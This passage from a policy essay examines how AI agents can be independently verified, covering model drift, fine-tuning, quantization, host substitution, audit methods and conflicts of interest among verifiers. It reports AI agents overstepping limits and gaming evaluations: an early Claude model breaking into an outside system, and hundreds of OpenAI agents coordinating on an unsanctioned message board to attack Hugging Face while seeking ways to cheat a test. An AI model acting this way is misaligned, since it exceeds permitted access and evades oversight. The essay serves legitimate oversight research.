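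METR's agreement with Anthropic is misleading without the reasons behind it. If the risk is low because a model cannot do much damage, the conclusion needs checking again as soon as the developer has a more capable model. It also provides little evidence about whether the model would resist temptation or manipulation if it could do more.

More access helps reviewers, but readers may be unable to check conclusions based on evidence they cannot see. METR saw extensive non-public data before publishing its November review of another part of the same report, on the risks of AI automating AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's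 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers.

In its March review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and said that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the model had broken into an outside system during a cybersecurity evaluation in January. The break-in did not happen in public use, so METR's remark was still correct, but Anthropic had missed it for months despite having complete access to its own records.

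Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a serious case. Staff found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Outside review was useful here even before the reviewer had read anything, because it made the company look again. The episode also suggests that a verifier should ask how thoroughly a company has searched before counting an absence of incidents as evidence.

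### What a verifier could sign today

The shop's verifier has an easier task than METR, because the harm is specific and ordinary software can limit it. According to a draft update to the ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI, quoted by Goel and colleagues, developers cannot prevent jailbreaks entirely but can reduce their frequency and consequences. If the order database gives the agent only the signed-in customer's orders, even a fraudster who fools the agent completely cannot get another customer's address without signing in as that customer. A verifier can inspect and test this restriction without predicting what the model will do.

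With invented figures, a responsible statement might read:

> Four experienced attackers spent 200 hours trying to make the agent reveal another customer's data and succeeded twice. The company then restricted the order database to the signed-in customer's own orders. We inspected the restriction, and neither attack worked afterwards. We tested version 4.2 of the agent, with the restriction, instructions and filters listed in the annex, in 5,000 simulated conversations modeled on a random sample of the shop's records, and found no leaks. If real conversations resemble these, we are 95 percent confident that the agent leaks data in fewer than 6 of every 10,000 conversations. Only 40 of the simulated conversations ran past 200 messages, too few to support a conclusion about long conversations. We do not know whether the agent could tell that this was a test. We give no opinion on attacks we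 did not try, on other versions of the agent, or on its behavior over the coming year.

The shop can make decisions with this statement, even though it does not contain the word "resists". At 2,000 conversations a day, a rate of 6 in 10,000 would still allow about one leak a day, so the test result alone should not satisfy a shop that cares about its customers' privacy. The database restriction is a better reason to buy the agent, and the shop should ask the company to promise in the contract not to loosen the restriction.

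## Whether a certificate still describes the running system

The verifier's statement about version 4.2 helps the shop only while version 4.2 is answering its customers. By summer the software company may have replaced the model, rewritten its instructions, connected a refund tool and moved the system to a cheaper host, while the certificate on its website looks the same. Any of these changes can mean that a tested property no longer holds, even if nobody intended that.

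### New weights and fine-tuning

A developer can replace a model without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. These models are long outdated and the task was arithmetic, but the comparison showed that a service can get much better or worse at a task in three months while keeping the same name.

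Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often such changes happen. For more than four months, they sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints (each is one model served by one host) and recorded the probabilities of the possible first words of the answer. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, five endpoints would together have about one change between quarterly tests.

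None of the 37 detected changes was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might have expected to stay fixed. No host confirmed a change. Two declined to share details and two did not reply. The method also cannot show whether a change made a model safer or less safe.

Fine-tuning is extra training on a customer's own examples. The software company might fine-tune its agent on a year of polite support chats. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that even harmless, widely used training data can weaken a model's safety, though less than harmful data does.

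*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) refines this result. In tests on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, ordinary harmless data did fairly modest damage. Data built to cause damage did much more, although every example had passed an automatic check for harmful content. A verifier therefore has to test a fine-tuned model again rather than approve it by inspecting the training data.

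A product that fails a retest may be repairable. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the mechanism that routes a request to a refusal, and that this also explains why developers can recover the lost refusals. Like most research on these changes, the paper studies refusals of harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence about how a system handles customers' addresses.

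### Instructions, tools and filters

The system prompt is the set of instructions that a company places before every conversation. Staff can rewrite it in a minute without changing the weights. Chauvin and colleagues recount that altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) varied the system prompt and the user's wording independently. With neutral wording in both, Gemini 3 Flash caught 52.8 percent of the cases it should have caught. A security-minded system prompt raised this to 98.5 percent, but it dropped to 85.7 percent when the user's wording also stressed security. A verifier therefore cannot test the two kinds of wording separately and add up the effects.

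A higher catch rate may also come with more false alarms. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested each frontier model on the same 50 items under 73 conditions and found that a system prompt mostly changes how readily a model refuses, with less effect on how well it tells dangerous requests from harmless ones. If the software company softens the agent's instructions because customers find the agent unhelpful, the change may also weaken the refusals that the verifier tested.

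Adding a tool can have a similar effect. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. Access to tools increased the share of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse on every benchmark, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate without tools, and its rate rose from 13.6 to 18.1 percent with them.

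*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted what it did with a tool. Models with tools carried out requests that they refused in chat, in the worst case 66 percent of them. Safety instructions may not close this gap. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that giving a model access to search made it refuse less often, and that adding safety instructions only partly reversed the change.

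The company needs to retest the whole agent, including conversations in which the agent doesn't use its new refund tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusals appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone instructs the model to use it.

Suppose the model leaks data in 10 of every 10,000 conversations and a filter blocks nine of those leaks, so the laboratory sees only one. If the company later switches the filter off because it also blocks harmless answers, the leak rate rises tenfold, even though the model and its instructions are the same. Someone who looked only at the model would miss this change, and would also miss a loosening of the database restriction.

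### Compression and a change of host

Running a large model is expensive, so hosts often compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits. They may then check that the answers are still good and assume that the safety behavior is also unchanged.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether answer quality is a reliable sign of safety in 45 compressed versions of six models. In nine of them, answer quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were made with two popular methods that store each weight in four bits. In versions with five or more bits per weight, refusals changed by less than three points, so a certificate could reasonably allow mild compression and require a new test for anything stronger. The largest models tested had about 7 billion weights, and refusals may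 fall less in bigger ones.

A host can also compress the KV cache, the working memory that holds the conversation so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on eleven models with up to 72 billion weights. Safety behavior collapsed suddenly, at six bits per number for one model family but not until two bits for another. This compression doesn't change the weights, so a certificate that identifies the model by its weights would still match.

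Unofficial resellers are probably the worst case of a change of host. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 endpoints at three services that claim to resell access to well-known models. Eleven failed an identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. Scores for harmful answers were slightly below the official level in some cases and nearly double it in others.

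A careful software company would not buy from such a reseller. But Zhang and colleagues also warn that an endpoint that passes once may serve something else later, and the risk applies to any host that does not disclose what it runs.

### Comparing a served model with a reference copy

An auditor can check a host without seeing its computers, by comparing its answers with those of a copy known to be genuine. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do it like this:

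1. The auditor chooses 20 to 25 prompts, such as unfinished passages from Wikipedia, and collects about ten answers per prompt from the genuine copy and ten from the host.
2. For two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same character.
3. The auditor averages this count over pairs from the genuine copy (*R*), pairs from the host (*H*) and mixed pairs (*M*).
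4. The distance between the two models is *R* + *H* − 2*M*.
5. The auditor repeats the calculation many times with two batches that both come from the genuine copy. If the host's distance is larger than nearly all of these, the host fails.

With invented figures, *R* might be 20, *H* 22 and *M* 17, which gives a distance of 8. If both models were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

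In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 endpoints at nine hosts that served Meta's Llama models. Eleven deviated from Meta's published weights. Some of these differed from Meta's model as much as another developer's model would. The test accepted two common levels of numerical precision, so a host could not fail for choosing one of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test.

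A deviation is not necessarily a safety problem. The distance was only moderately related to differences in coding accuracy, and the test did not measure refusals.

Honest hosts also differ in how much randomness they allow and whether they add default instructions, and they often document neither. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allowed for such variation and then simulated hosts that answered 10 percent of requests with another model. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test caught none of them with 200 requests. The company's own method caught them at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It caught none in one of the other three settings, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

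Dishonest hosts are even harder to audit. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a host may recognize an auditor's requests and send only those to the genuine model. The auditor's requests therefore have to look like ordinary traffic, as they do when a model can recognize a test.

If a model's weights are secret, the auditor has no independent copy but can compare the model's answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this with few tokens. It uses prompts for which two possible first words are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and one of the words stops appearing in the answers.

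Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed lasting changes on eight. One change matched a host's public notice that it had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a newer, larger one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method is so sensitive that new chips or software might also set it off without affecting safety. An alarm therefore justifies running a safety test but not withdrawing a certificate.

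### Running the audit inside protected hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that encrypts its memory and can sign a statement of what software it has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it to connect a test result to a particular model. Their design has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer compresses it inside one. The hardware signs a record that the small version came from the large one.
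2. **Audit.** The developer loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads the encrypted test questions and code. Neither can see the other's material. The enclave runs the test, and the hardware signs a record that links the result to digital fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. The record goes into a public log.
3. **Use.** When a customer uses the model, another enclave checks its fingerprint against the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record of which model produced it and how that model scored.

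The last step is attractive because the shop would no longer have to ask whether version 4.2 was still running. A different set of weights would fail the check.

The prototype is slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues used it to run a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights on Amazon's hardware. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. The prototype produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. The researchers expect a finished system on graphics chips with enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

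Customers still have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such enclaves. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would help protect the result from tampering, but a single compromised enclave could then leak the model.

A deeper weakness of the preparation step is that it lets a developer audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, assuming that the compressed model is a valid approximation. The signature proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the full one. Kadadekar's results cast doubt on that assumption, since compression changed refusals drastically in some models and hardly at all in others.

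### Identity is not safety

Comparing answers can provide evidence that the model is the same one as before. The enclave can prove that a certain test ran on certain weights and gave a certain result. Neither proves that the model is safe. If the laboratory forgot to test for instructions hidden in receipts, the shop could prove that it is running the model the laboratory tested without knowing how that model responds to such instructions.

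Both methods can also miss changes outside the weights. The table shows what each would probably notice if the software company changed its agent.

| Change | Comparing answers | Signed audit in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or fine-tuning | Usually | Yes |
| Compressed weights | Often, but less reliably if compression is mild | Yes |
| Compressed working memory | If ordinary answers change | If the record covers the software that runs the model |
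| New instructions | If ordinary answers change | If the record covers the instructions |
| New tool | If the comparison includes tools | If the record covers the list of tools |
| Looser filter | If a prompt triggers the filter | If the record covers the filter |
| New host | If it runs the model differently | Yes, since the new host needs its own signed records |

The row on filters is a particular concern because passages from Wikipedia will not trigger a filter that blocks customers' addresses. The company could switch that filter off and still pass every comparison, so an auditor would have to include some prompts that should trigger it.

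### When to test again

Certification schemes deal with change in three main ways. They test at fixed intervals, test after important changes, or watch the system continuously.

When tests run at fixed intervals, a harmful change can go undetected until the next test. Suppose that tests come every 90 days, that the change is equally likely to arrive on any day, and that the next test always catches it. The change would then stay live for an average of 45 days. At 2,000 conversations a day, the shop's customers would have an average of 90,000 conversations with the altered agent. If it leaked data in one of every 1,000 conversations, that would be 90 leaks.

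Real tests sometimes miss changes. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each test has a 50% chance of catching the change, which adds one interval to the average time before detection.

| Time between tests | Average time live, if the next test catches the change | Average time live, if each test catches it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 183 days | 548 days |
| 90 days, as in AIUC-1 | 45 days | 135 days |
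| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 36 hours |

A monthly test that catches half of the harmful changes is therefore as good, on average, as a quarterly test that catches all of them. This holds only if the misses are random. A test that leaves out the relevant attack will miss the change however often the laboratory repeats it.

Retests also need enough repetition to separate a real change from chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Even the most stable model had a flip rate of 18.4 percent in its decisions to refuse or comply, though the model itself had not changed. If the agent refuses a request in April and answers it in July, the laboratory should repeat the request many more times before attributing the difference to an update.

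The EU's AI Act gives more weight to the importance of a change, requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

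This rule can work better than a calendar, because a provider that tests before it releases a change leaves no gap. It also avoids a full assessment after a trivial change, such as a corrected spelling mistake. But the provider has to judge whether a change affects compliance, and often nobody can know that without a test. A company that compressed its model and saw no loss of quality could honestly conclude that nothing important had changed. If the host compressed the working memory without telling anyone, the company would not know there was a change to assess.

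Continuous monitoring can fill part of this gap, and Brundage and colleagues introduce it at their two highest assurance levels. A cheap hourly detector could trigger a short safety test whenever the model's answers shift. Chauvin's two teams found roughly one to two and a half changes per endpoint per year, so a verifier might need only a few extra tests. If the test took three days, a harmful change would stay live for about three days instead of 45, provided both the detector and the test caught it. Suspending the agent during the test would reduce this to about an hour, but few shops would want to suspend customer service over a false alarm.

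The shop could combine all three approaches in its contract. The certificate would list the model's weights, instructions, tools, filters, compression and host. The company would have to announce any change to these and pass a short test before releasing it. An hourly detector would check for unannounced changes, and a fuller test every quarter would check for problems the short one missed. When the company swapped the model in March, customers would get the new one only after it passed the short test.

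## Whether the client who pays bends the verdict

In that contract, the software company would still choose and pay the laboratory that runs the tests. The laboratory would presumably want to test the next version too. Client pressure is the influence that the party being checked has on a verifier's judgment because it chooses and pays the verifier. The best evidence of how strong this pressure can be, and of what reduces it, comes from pollution audits in western India.

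### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who measures pollution in three seasons and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The written rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to recertify every two years, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

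Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a two-year reform with four parts:

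1. **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Central pay.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff of independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
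4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Back-checks at a sample of these plants showed that 29 percent of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under it.

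Under the reform, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a drop of about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for the plants in the reform, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reform than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) The drop was modest, but it came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which face the regulator's harshest penalties.

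The four parts were introduced together, so nobody can tell from the trial how much each contributed. Auditors may have become more truthful because the plant could no longer dismiss them or because somebody was checking their work. Their fee had also nearly doubled, so they could afford to do the work and had more to lose. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that pay for accuracy helped on its own in the second year, but that evidence does not come from random assignment.

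They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can still bribe an auditor who earns a good flat fee. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will keep getting work despite the back-checks. Changing only who pays the auditors could therefore produce much less than an 80 percent improvement.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. AI verifiers may well be more honest than the auditors in the trial, who perhaps skipped the measurements. The trial is stronger evidence that client pressure can ruin a certification scheme than that it usually does.

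### Bond raters and emissions testers

Credit ratings are a milder case. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and everyone eventually finds out whether the borrower did. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher at first. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. The average increase was only about a fifth of a rating category, but it was worth about $51,000 a year in lower interest to an issuer in 1974.

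S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. Client pressure would produce this pattern, but a higher rating can also be a better-informed one. Becker and Milbourn (2009) note in *Reputation and competition* that agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays them, so a paying company might show the agency good news that investors cannot see.

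Becker and Milbourn's own study examines the quality of ratings over roughly the decade from the mid-1990s, when a third agency, Fitch, grew from about 10 percent of the US market for corporate bond ratings to about a third. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. As competition from Fitch increased, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded. The later version, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), adds that the ratings became worse at predicting default, whereas they should have become better at it if the agencies had simply been better informed.

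This evidence is weaker than the comparison around S&P's switch, because Fitch may have grown in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's share and an industry's profits or demand for debt, but other unmeasured causes are possible.

Competition does not always have this effect either. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that, from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. Becker and Milbourn also cite evidence that competition made stock analysts less biased. The users of analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly, so a more accurate analyst can win business from a flattering one.

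Car owners in New York are more like AI developers, since they choose the business that tests them and want a pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The second finding suggests that the risk of losing next year's business can make a facility lenient even without a bribe.

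### Whether reputation restrains verifiers

Verifiers often reply that their reputation is worth more than any client. S&P and Moody's both said they put reputation above revenue, in remarks from 2007 and 2008 that Becker and Milbourn collected. The financial crisis then exposed how inflated many of the industry's ratings of mortgage-backed securities had been.

Concern for reputation can still keep a verifier honest, and economists have worked out when it should. Suppose a lenient verdict gains a verifier *G* today, the chance of exposure is *q*, and exposure would cost the verifier future profits worth *V*. Honesty pays when *G* is less than *q* × *V*. With invented figures, if leniency brings in $100,000 and the verifier's reputation is worth $2 million, honesty pays when the chance of exposure is above 5 percent. If new competitors reduce the value of that reputation to $500,000, the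 chance has to be above 20 percent.

Competition can also discipline verifiers, because disappointed users can punish one only if they can turn to another. But the studies of Fitch and of emissions tests suggest that competition's harmful effect can be stronger when the client chooses the verifier.

The chance of exposure is probably low for the shop's agent. A bond default is public, but a customer may never learn that the agent gave away their address. Even if the leak is discovered, the verifier may be able to point out that the certificate excluded that kind of attack.

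The effect of a reputation also depends on who knows about it and what they want. In Gujarat's old system, a reputation for leniency could win an auditor more work. Reputation protects the shop only if the shop can tell strict laboratories from lenient ones and won't rely on a lenient laboratory's certificate when deciding what to buy.

*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* gives more weight to reputation, which in its economic model keeps ratings sound whether investors or issuers pay. The paper argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than the source of payment did. If that is right, lawmakers should be careful about attaching legal benefits to AI certificates, because a developer that needs a certificate for its legal effect may not care whether anyone believes it.

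### METR at OpenAI

An AI evaluator can face pressure from a client even when the client pays no fee. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test and seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

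METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy. It did accept free credits for OpenAI's models, and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, brought up the credits when discussing California's SB 813, which had just passed the legislature. Stan also pointed out that METR's analysis relied on a model from the same family as one in the attack.

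METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts, and about 5 percent of the attacking agents were instances of the same model. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which three people could not have read in the time they had. METR warned that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and said it could not rule out that the model had lied.

The credits themselves are a fairly weak tie, because they covered the cost of the analysis rather than adding to METR's income. OpenAI's control over the terms seems more important:

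- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. They left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.
- **Data.** METR could request records but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not question the research model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents, which OpenAI had deactivated.
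- **Publication.** METR could describe the scope and terms in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR stated that, apart from cases noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.
- **Editing.** OpenAI commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

OpenAI also gave METR generous access. It provided transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, let METR talk at length with nine researchers, and invited the team back twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data or asked how OpenAI had compiled it. The published report is not flattering to OpenAI.

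In a footnote, METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies. The team knew it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and "these considerations impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. METR stood by its substantive conclusions.

This comes very close to client pressure, though no fee was paid. METR's admission makes it more believable, but readers still cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted a neutral investigator with the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

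Three weeks later, more than 100 people in the field signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter bars developers from owning or governing the evaluators they bring in, giving them other significant business, or making any reward depend on the findings. It also requires evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. METR's investigation does well on payment and disclosure but less well on editorial control, because OpenAI decided which confidential facts METR could publish.

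### AIUC's several roles

AIUC has a more direct financial stake in its results, since it insures the agents it certifies. Its founders argue that the insurance keeps it honest, because AIUC would lose money if a certified agent caused a loss.

An insurer has a stronger reason to avoid false passes than a conventional certifier, because it has to pay the resulting claims, while the certifier may lose only some reputation. AIUC would also learn from claims which kinds of failure its tests had missed, and it could add them to the next quarterly update.

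In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser reports that the critic Zack Korman disagrees and sees conflicts of interest at every step, from writing the standard to selling the insurance. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings that issuers pay for, and adds that the audit firms compete for repeat business.

A calculation shows how far insurance could align AIUC's interests with the shop's. Suppose AIUC would earn $60,000 in fees and premiums if a doubtful agent passed and nothing if it failed, and a leak would lead to a $500,000 claim.

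| Chance of a claim | Expected cost of claims | Expected profit if the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| 20% | $100,000 | Loss of $40,000 |

With these invented figures, AIUC has a good reason to reject the worst agent, but it would gain by passing one with a 5 percent chance of a costly leak. The shop might consider that risk far too high. An insurer can also accept a bad risk by charging more for it, whereas a certificate applies the same standard to every agent.

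Some harm never leads to an insurance claim. If the agent tells a customer's violent former husband where she lives, she bears most of the harm and may never find out how he got the address. The incentive also weakens if the policy has a low limit, if the client buys no insurance, or if another insurer carries the risk and AIUC only earns a commission. The founders' argument is therefore strongest for expensive, visible failures that AIUC must pay for. AIUC could make it more convincing by publishing how much of each loss it bears and how often certified agents lead to claims.

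### What each remedy leaves in place

Several remedies exist for client pressure, and they work on different parts of it.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers know about the tie | The tie |
| Ban on fees tied to results | The client cannot pay extra for a pass | The hope of being hired again |
| Rotation | No client is permanent | The next client's choice |
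| Random assignment | The client cannot pick a lenient verifier | Bribes, careless work and low fees |
| Pooled funding | The client does not pay its own verifier | The client's choice, unless someone else assigns the verifier |
| Back-checks and pay for accuracy | Honest, careful work pays better | Faults that both teams miss |

Disclosure helps only if readers can use it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study in which participants' ratings leaned towards their clients' investment positions, but less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. A bank's security team might scrutinize an AI certificate as such investors would a rating, but a small shop probably could not.

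Illinois and California chose to ban fees tied to results. The ban is worth having because it stops the crudest kind of deal. But it would not have removed the pressure on emissions testers, whose customers did not return after a failed test, or on METR, which worried about its future access.

**Rotation** did not stop false passes from being common in Gujarat, which already required plants to change audit firms after three years. A firm that had to leave one plant could use its reputation for leniency to find another. Rotation may help more against the sympathy that grows in a long relationship, but in frontier AI it would also force out auditors just as they had come to understand a developer's systems.

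Assigning verifiers at random prevents the client from choosing its own, but in AI it is difficult to find enough qualified verifiers. Someone who is good at attacking AI customer-service agents may know nothing about bioweapons, so each verifier would have to be drawn from specialists in the relevant area. If only two firms could audit a certain kind of model, the developer could easily guess which one to build a relationship with.

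Pooled funding has support beyond Gujarat. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an industry fund with clear rules on who qualifies as an independent assessor, including a record of attacking AI systems and good internal security. But it also warns that money alone is not enough. Contributors to a pool may also prefer a particular verdict. For example, some shops paying for the next test of an agent they had already bought might not want to hear that they had chosen badly.

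Financial auditing offers a compromise in which the company pays the auditor but management doesn't choose it. Thomson Reuters' *Saying Audit Quality Is Stronger Than Ever* reports a dispute about whether this works. Lynn Turner objects that the money still comes from the audited company, and wants to end that arrangement. Julie Bell Lindsay, who heads the auditors' group CAQ, denies any inherent bias, since US law puts independent board committees in charge of hiring auditors and negotiating their fees. Such a committee could help at a large AI developer, though its members would still owe their duties to the developer and its shareholders rather than to the public. The company behind the shop's agent may be too small to have one.

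### The proposed clearinghouse

The most complete remedy on offer in the United States is a federal clearinghouse that would act as a neutral intermediary between AI developers and private auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh propose it in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 28 September 2026). The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to audits, and finance the system with an opt-in fee collected from the industry.

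Garcia and Siegel Singh would keep private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They want Congress to make sure the government can still oversee those auditors.

The plan resembles the Gujarat reform in the two respects that matter most for client pressure. A developer could not shop for a lenient auditor, and no auditor would depend on a single developer's fee. A lottery among qualified auditors would be the safest way to assign them, because developers could lobby an official who made the matches by hand.

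The opt-in fee is the plan's main weakness compared with the Gujarat trial. Plants in the trial had to use the auditor they were given, and the regulator could close a plant that submitted no audit. (About 30 percent of plants in both groups still submitted none, often because they disputed that the rule applied to them.) A developer that dislikes the clearinghouse's auditors might stop contributing. If a handful of large companies provided most of the money, the clearinghouse itself would come under client pressure. Congress could prevent this by making the fee and the audit compulsory for the largest developers.

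The fee also has to cover the work. Even honest auditors in Gujarat could hardly have taken every reading at the old market price. METR used $400,000 of computing in six days at OpenAI, on top of salaries. A flat fee that ignored such costs would encourage auditors to test less.

The clearinghouse would also need back-checks and some reward for accuracy to expect anything like Gujarat's results. Back-checks are easier with AI because a second laboratory can run the same test on a stored copy of the same agent, whereas wastewater changes between the audit and the back-check. The second laboratory could quickly discover if the first had invented its results or stopped after 500 of the promised 5,000 conversations.

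Weak attacks by the first laboratory are much harder to discover. Gujarat's back-checkers used the same procedures as the auditors, and those procedures measured what people cared about. Two AI laboratories could use the same weak attacks and agree perfectly. If the second laboratory tried its own attacks and found a leak, the first might have been lenient, less skilled or less lucky. A bonus for agreement could even discourage auditors from trying anything unusual.

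Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) that might help, which is to secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. The clearinghouse could make 20 copies of the shop's agent and plant a leak in ten of them, for example by making the agent reveal an address whenever a receipt contains a certain phrase. An auditor who found nine of the leaks would deserve more assignments than one who found three. The exercise would test both skill and honesty, and the clearinghouse would know the right answers in advance.

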